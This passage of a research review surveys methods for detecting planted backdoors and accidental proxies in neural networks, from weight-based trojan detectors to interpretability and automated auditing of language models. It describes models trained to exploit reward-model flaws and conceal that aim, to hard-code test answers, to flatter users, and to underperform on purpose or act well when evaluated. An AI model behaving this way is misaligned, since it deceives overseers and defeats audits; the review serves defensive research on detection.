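This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because most public models are fine-tuned, which means they were made by training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Horwitz and colleagues looked at about 250,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that half descended from 20 originals.

### When the test faults differ from the training faults

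Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two faulty networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The faulty network scores higher in five of the six pairings of a faulty network with a sound one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

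Much of the early work took place in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that ran a series of competitions. Teams received networks labelled as sound or faulty and submitted detectors, which were then tested on other networks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple entry. The team subtracted the original model's weights from those of each fine-tuned network, rescaled the differences, and kept the 1,000 that best separated sound networks from faulty ones. A linear classifier then multiplied each of these differences by a number set in training and added up the results.

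This gave an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five competition rounds. In a sixth, where the faults in the test networks differed from those in the training networks, it was 0.52. Sorting the weights helped with networks trained from random starts, raising the AUROC for one group of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting usually made results worse for fine-tuned networks, because their positions already corresponded and it discarded useful information.

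It's also unclear what such a detector responds to. Huster and colleagues found that in one round, the average size of the weights did not separate faulty networks from the others at all, although faulty networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small cue. Yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. A detector could therefore succeed by using a proxy itself, namely some by-product of how researchers made the faulty networks.

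*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are known examples for comparison. In large, complex models, the signs of a fault become too faint to stand out.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A detector for fine-tuned language models can examine just the change in weights. This change often comes as a LoRA adapter, which people can download and add to a model they already have.

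Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter with 20 statistics, five for each of four weight matrices in one layer. Most describe the matrix's singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts at right angles, and the singular values are the sizes of those parts. Reordering the units doesn't change them. If the sizes are 8, 1 and 1, the largest part makes up 80% of the total, and if they are 4, 3 and 3, it makes up 40%. A planted fault is usually a narrow behaviour, so it should concentrate the adapter's change to the weights in a few parts, and the faulty adapters did show this pattern.

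For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a detector on 400 harmless and 100 faulty adapters. All three detectors classified 100 new adapters without a mistake, but the faults in these adapters were of the same kinds as in training.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on kinds of fault that were missing from their training. The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.48 when trained on one kind of fault and tested on another. It did little better when trained and tested on the same kind, so unfamiliar faults don't fully explain the low score. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to this detector, because *Z-PEFT* used a version with five statistics instead of 20, and the paper's collection of adapters included only two of the four matrices.

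Their own detector, Z-PEFT, calculates similar statistics for many small pieces of the model instead of for one layer. Its AUROC was 0.999 on the kinds of adapter and fault it had trained on. When they left one kind of fault at a time out of training, its AUROC on that fault ranged from 0.64 to 0.998. On adapters made by one method left out of training, it fell to 0.26, much worse than guessing. The detector usually gave the harmless adapters in that test higher suspicion scores than the faulty ones, and a user could not have known this from the scores alone.

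These detectors report only how suspicious a change is. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the change in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains one adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, using 4,660 for training and keeping 100 for testing. Each version had a different favourite topic that it brought up only when the prompt contained a secret cue.

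Another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the true topic. The average was about 4.8 for two of the models in the study, compared with about 1.2 when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model what it had been trained on. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics did poorly on a different task. It scored no more than 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned, while an adapter trained on that task scored over 4.

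Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret cue instead of the topic. These failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. This result is more important for finding proxies, because the cue is what an engineer needs to find. For example, an engineer can already see that a road-following network steers, but wants to know that it uses the grass to do so.

It's also uncertain whether the method reads weights at all. The fine-tuned model has to run to produce its description, so the adapter may be responding to activations instead. Goel and colleagues leave this open.

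### A language model that reads weights

Huster's and Pitzalis's detectors both need examples of faulty networks to learn from. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to do without such examples by training a language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, to answer questions about the weights of much smaller networks.

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Kabra and colleagues put weights into the same form:

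1. Cut each weight matrix of the small network into rows of 8 or 16 weights.
2. Multiply each row by a trained matrix that turns it into 2,048 numbers, the length that Qwen uses for a token.
3. Add another list of numbers that marks which matrix the row came from.
4. Give Qwen all the rows together with a question in plain English.

Qwen was first trained to predict a small network's output, to test whether it could use the weights at all. It learned to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, but when it had to reproduce a whole block of hidden units, its accuracy levelled off at 45%.

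The block adds its result to a running total, so the total before the block is a fair guide to the total after it. A classifier that used only the earlier total would be right 45.1% of the time. Kabra and colleagues concluded that Qwen scored poorly because it had learned this shortcut instead of processing the weight matrices. They investigated because the score was poor, and if the shortcut had been right 95% of the time, they might easily have taken it for success. They solved the problem by having Qwen do only the multiplications while ordinary code did the remaining steps, which reached 99% accuracy on new networks.

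A program can find faults without predicting every output, so Qwen was trained on 17 questions about a network's general condition, such as whether any hidden units are dead and whether the weights suggest a shortcut tied to a particular input. The roughly 4,400 training networks were either normal or had one of several harmless anomalies, such as random noise in the weights, hidden units set to zero or unusually large attention weights. None had a planted fault of the kind used in the test. The closest anomaly was a network in which one word always favoured one answer, so the test faults were new to Qwen but not entirely unlike its training.

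The main test used 50 sound and 50 faulty networks. Kabra and colleagues turned the answers to 13 questions into a single suspicion score for each network. On one type of planted fault, the AUROC was 0.93, averaged over five runs. On a mixture of four types, it was 0.81. The table compares Qwen on each type in the mixture with a hand-made statistic based on the attention weights:

| Type of planted fault | Hand-made statistic | Qwen |
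|---|---|---|
| A (the type in the first test) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The hand-made statistic was about as good as Qwen on types A and B but no better than guessing on C and D. Qwen is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know which type to expect. There were probably only about a dozen faulty networks of each type, so small differences in the table mean little.

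It isn't clear how much the language model contributes. A simple probe on Qwen's early layers already separated sound from faulty networks with an AUROC of 0.88. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same harmless anomalies would do as well. They also acknowledge that Qwen detects statistical signs that tend to accompany faults, not their mechanism.

The program read tiny networks, with about 2,000 weights each. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in every row of weights will become impractical beyond a few million weights. Even if each row held 4,096 weights, a model with 8 billion weights would have about two million rows. The researchers suggest compressing the weights first, but have not tested whether compression would preserve the signs of a fault.

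### How many alarms would be false

An AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show how many alarms would be correct in practice, because that depends on where the user sets the threshold and on how common faults are. At one threshold, Qwen caught 94% of the networks with type A faults and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 models, of which 10 are faulty. The detector catches 94% of the 10, or about 9. It also flags 20% of the 990 sound models, which is 198. Of about 207 alarms, fewer than one in twenty is correct. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show what happens if the false-alarm rate is lower or faults are more common:

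| Faulty models in 1,000 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9 | 198 | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 49% |
| 500 | 20% | 470 | 100 | 82% |

The last row has the same proportion of faulty networks as the test by Kabra and colleagues. A detector that looks reliable in such a test can therefore produce mostly false alarms where faults are rare.

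The detector could still be useful as a first check. In the first case, someone could examine 207 models closely instead of 1,000 and would probably miss at most one faulty model. But the detector gives little guidance on what to look for in those models. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about weight analysis in general, and suggest following it with a search for the input that triggers the fault. That search may also fail, since theoretical work shows that some planted faults could escape any efficient test of behaviour.

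### From planted faults to accidental proxies

Researchers plant faults because a detector needs examples with known answers. There is little direct evidence on whether success on these examples carries over to proxies that arise by accident.

Reese and colleagues took the question seriously because detectors kept flagging some networks that had no planted fault. In nine of the twelve TrojAI rounds they examined, at least half the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of the networks without a planted fault. These networks may have learned accidental shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". If so, some of the apparent false alarms were detections of real but unplanted faults.

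The evidence is inconclusive. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged networks had been trained on the same text collection, one of 11. That collection may have encouraged shortcuts, or it may have been unusual enough to confuse the detectors. Many of the detectors also searched for suspicious inputs instead of analysing weights, so the pattern is weak evidence about weights in particular.

Reese and colleagues needed a separate measure of accidental shortcuts, so they developed one based on behaviour and tried it on a network that classifies satellite images. The network's error rate on military facilities was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than at other times. The time of day doesn't change what a building is, so the network may have been relying on something that varies with the time of day, such as the light. Reese and colleagues left it to future work to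 check whether networks with stronger shortcuts of this kind cause more false alarms.

Accidental proxies are probably harder to detect than planted faults. A planted fault usually has to override everything else the network has learned, so Pitzalis and colleagues expect it to leave a distinctive mark. They warn that results may differ for faults that arise naturally. When Reese and colleagues searched image classifiers with no planted faults for small patches that would change their answers, they found some, but these worked less reliably than planted ones. A proxy such as grass doesn't need to override anything, because it can add to the output alongside the lane line, through weights that look like those of any useful feature.

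A detector learns how faulty networks differ from sound ones, so it needs examples of both. If every road in the training data has grass beside it, all the networks trained on that data may rely on the grass, leaving no sound ones for comparison. Methods that subtract the original model's weights also miss any proxy that the original model already relied on and fine-tuning did not change, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

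The most encouraging evidence comes from a method that needs no labelled faults. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights of three public language models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They interpreted the directions by finding text whose activations aligned with them. This revealed several training emphases that they believe nobody had documented, including mathematical problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could confirm that it contained the relevant material.

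These features came from ordinary commercial and research models, and nobody had planted them. But they are subjects that the training data emphasised, probably on purpose in some cases, rather than cues that stand in for a right answer. A direction for emoji shows that fine-tuning changed how the model handles emoji, but not whether the model treats an emoji as a sign of, say, a friendly customer when it should be reading the complaint.

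A more direct test would be to train several hundred road-following networks on roads with grass and several hundred on roads with varied edges, then see whether a detector could tell the two groups apart. Horwitz and colleagues' classifier could recover which classes a network had trained on, which suggests that this test might work if all the networks started from the same weights. But to set up the two groups, the experimenter would already have to suspect that grass was the proxy.

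## Does looking inside a large language model find proxies that testing misses?

Anyone who can inspect a model can also run it, which usually takes less effort. Inspection is worthwhile if it finds proxies that a tester with similar resources would miss. To measure this, researchers take a model with a fault they know about, or a behaviour they can check, and compare how well people or programs do with and without tools for looking inside it. Most of these tools use activations, and some combine activations with weights. None of the comparisons below tested weights alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about weight inspection.

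### Explanations for people who don't know the cue

An early comparison by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave discouraging results. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted a classifier as faulty if it then reassigned more than 85% of those images to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if, for every cue, it reassigned fewer than 10%.

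They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the pixels that most affected an answer, concept scores for how strongly answers depend on a property the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. All three use gradients, which measure how much the output or the error would change if a pixel, activation or weight changed slightly. Gradients depend on both weights and activations.

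On images with the hospital tag, the heat maps of faulty classifiers highlighted the tag. The maps of sound classifiers tended to highlight it too, even though those classifiers didn't rely on it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the medians:

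| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, people not told about cues | Faulty classifier, people not told | Faulty classifier, people told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation were more doubtful about the faulty classifier, but their median rating of 3 was not a clear rejection. Only people who knew about the possible cues and had concept scores for them rejected it. The lists of training images made people as doubtful about the sound classifier as about the faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

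### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Another approach is to list everything inside the model that affects its answers and have a person review the list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and testing on held-out biographies of the same kind could not have shown whether the classifier relied on it.

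Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep the most important ones. Here there were 67.
3. Look at the text that activates each feature and the words that it makes more likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
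4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, if necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so step 2 uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each one. If a feature's activation is 3 and the classifier's score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, removing the feature should lower the score by about 0.6. The slope can change as the activation falls, so Marks and colleagues combined gradients from ten points between the actual activation and zero. SHIFT used the weights only in this calculation, and the researchers judged the features by their activations and effects.

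They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means that gender made no difference:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
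| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender points to the right profession in half of these biographies and to the wrong one in the other half. Accuracy on the first half is the sum of the first two columns minus 50. The original classifier was 99% accurate on the first half but only about 25% accurate on the second. Removing the features changed these figures to about 93% and 85%.

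This result depended on using features rather than individual hidden units. The researchers could make sense of almost none of the units, and when they used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 units most responsible for the gender signal, accuracy rose only to 75.5%.

Later work supports the repair. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that the repair also improved a biased classifier built on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model judging the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks features differently and reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's on the same biographies.

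SHIFT doesn't need biographies of male nurses, which is an advantage when such examples don't exist. But the researchers who judged the features had chosen the data and knew that gender was the proxy. A tester with the same suspicion could have swapped "she" and "he" in a few biographies and seen the answers change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that inspection can help remove a proxy than evidence that it can find one nobody suspects.

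### Proposing shortcuts from the training data

UNMASK, a program that Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built for text classifiers, reads neither weights nor activations. It looks for possible shortcuts in the training data and then tests whether the classifier uses them:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
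2. UNMASK runs these programs on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate portions of it.
3. It checks whether the classifier favours that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. If the classifier's probability for the label then falls by enough, the classifier was using the pattern.

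Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs containing the word "never" as for other pairs. This would be true if, for example, half of the pairs containing "never" were contradictions, compared with about 26% of the others.

UNMASK selected ten patterns, such as many shared words between the two sentences. The BERT classifier used nine of them, and a classifier built on RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Neither classifier used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10. The training data can therefore suggest a proxy, but the model must be tested to find out whether it relies on that proxy.

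Researchers had already published the main shortcuts in MNLI, and the language model that proposed patterns may have learned them from that work, so a second test is more informative. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without using their annotations. Ravuru and Srivastava then balanced the data by these patterns and retrained the last layer of a BERT classifier. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% in an earlier result that used the human annotations.

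On film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns of sentiment words and found that the classifier used none of them as a shortcut. But the edits could hardly have shown anything else. To remove "wonderful" from a positive review and keep it positive, the editor has to leave or add other praise, so a classifier that counts words of praise would still label it positive.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise, which rules out many cues of tone or topic. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this restriction, so it could in principle reveal proxies that UNMASK would miss. Nobody seems to have run both on the same classifier.

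### Length, formatting and refusals in reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality, and the language model then learns to write longer answers.

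Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest patterns linked features such as length and formatting to rejected answers. A reward model could therefore score well on that part by preferring short, plain answers. Among mathematical answers, the preferred ones tended to open in the style of a teacher. In the part on factual accuracy, headings separated preferred answers from rejected ones.

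In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. They aren't necessarily a proxy, because refusing may be the right answer to a dangerous request. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model, so these results show which shortcuts the benchmark would reward, but not whether any reward model uses them.

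### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, who also led the work on SHIFT, and a different group of colleagues described a language model with a related fault. They had trained it to exploit flaws in its reward model and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then examined the model with a range of tools, and three discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

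*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the successful approach as inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active, so the teams read activations. The 2025 paper also introduced a technique that needs no internal access. An auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training the model to conceal something in its replies may not affect what it writes as the user.

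The exercise is encouraging for inspection, but it involved only one model, and participants used several tools, so it is unclear how much inspection added. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. In a different exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, prompting was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose, so testing can also fail when a model's behaviour hides the fault.

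### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests and writing code that appears to work only because it contains the test answers. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour.

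Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

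The three best tools used another language model to write a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because Haiku 4.5 rarely used the techniques well.

All five internal tools read or changed activations. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against admitting it, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

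A sparse autoencoder made a clear difference in one case. Ordinary chat revealed a model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Adding the autoencoder, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government, raised this to eight. But supplying the opening words of many of the model's replies revealed the opposition in 15 runs.

Sometimes a tool provided the right clue and Haiku 4.5 didn't follow it up. In a model that wrote test answers into its code, one active feature concerned the input and output formats of programming competitions. Haiku 4.5 still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have found more with the same tools, so these results partly measure Haiku 4.5's ability.

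### Which facts decide the answer?

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are habits rather than proxies, which are cues that determine an answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether inspection can identify such cues. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. Some models also learned to explain the true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation.

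An investigator saw a model's answers to ten random questions and tried to predict its other answers. It could also use either the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much the tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information (in nats) that the tool provides about an answer beyond what the investigator already has. If the investigator already has a truthful explanation of the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats.

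Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when its explanations were truthful, and gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points when explanations were false or missing. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows connections between transcoder features, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients responded to which facts affected the decision, while most other tools mainly responded to what the facts were. A search for proxies needs to find which facts affect the decision, because a model can encode a fact without using it.

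The random questions put testing at a disadvantage. A tester who could choose the questions might describe one car, then change one fact at a time. With ten facts, this would take eleven questions and would probably reveal much of a simple rule.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted more realistic proxies. They trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or choose a low dose if the patient was Asian. A language model audited 163 of these models and did best with race and worst with age. All three internal tools, which worked on activations, helped with race. But one of them, steering towards honesty, lowered the score for age by 0.21 on a 1-to-5 scale.

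Without internal tools, the auditor did better the more often the model's written reasoning openly used the patient's gender, age or race (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools can add the most when the reasoning leaves the proxy out. The auditor also began with ten answers to questions that contained the cue, an advantage nobody would have with an unsuspected proxy.

### Are planted faults a fair test?

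A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, depending on how the researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, into small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the habit with four tools that read or changed activations.

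The results varied widely between training methods. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's replies. Many tests of inspection use habits that researchers added afterwards with a narrow set of examples, so they may overstate how well inspection works.

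Wang and colleagues found that the bias can also work against internal tools. Across 19 models with the same three habits, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Careless training can damage a model and make an internal tool look worse than it would on an undamaged one.

### Faults that nobody planted

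Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by studying behaviours that arose in ordinary use. Their program, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts and has a language model look for unexpected replies. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30. It had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Names are a natural proxy because they usually describe what the inputs mean.

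CHIVE found this without anyone suggesting the cue. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, while Gao and colleagues spent about a day of human work on each circuit in their sparse models.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to score three internal tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its estimates. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the estimates, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

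The tools usually detected both the cue and the behaviour but not the connection between them. In cases where the edit mattered, one tool's written descriptions identified the cue as the cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. Planted faults are easier to find because they often activate a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. A natural proxy is usually in the prompt already, so its activation doesn't stand out. Similarly, an active grass feature in a road-following network would look normal on any road with grass beside it.

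This is strong evidence against using these tools to find proxies that a simple edit can reveal. But Karvonen and colleagues could score only behaviours whose causes they could confirm by editing prompts, so the comparison leaves out the faults that testing is worst at finding.

### When testing is not enough

Researchers may not have needed inspection for some of its published successes. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. One model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Anyone who guesses this can search the training data for such pairs without inspecting the model.

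Other questions have no simple test. Suppose a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being evaluated, but its written reasoning doesn't mention this. Researchers could edit the prompt to look less like a test, but the edit may change other things that affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools are most valuable in such cases, but the tools' results are also hard to check there. They consider it a bad sign that the tools fail on easier cases, where the results can be checked.

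Leading laboratories are investing in inspection partly because they expect other evidence to get worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team wants to monitor activations directly and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, including which parts of the context led to it. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three tools on a question close to that last one.

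Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Barez and colleagues agree that behavioural safety measures can fail against sophisticated faults such as deception, but say it isn't clear that current internal methods can deal with them either. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of inspection.

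*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to reveal a fault by changing a model's weights. The researchers fine-tune a limited set of the weights on a small, fixed collection of prompts and replies. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours without anyone knowing what triggered them, and the prompts and replies didn't have to closely resemble the behaviour. The researchers have yet to compare the method with other auditing methods.

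Reading weights might also reveal the links between cues and behaviours that were missing from the activation tools' output. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may be inherently incomplete evidence of causes, and that finding these links may require access to weights or circuits. They also suggest that the links may be present in the activations but invisible to current tools, or that investigators may need to use those tools better. Making the same predictions with a weight-based tool would help to decide between these three explanations.
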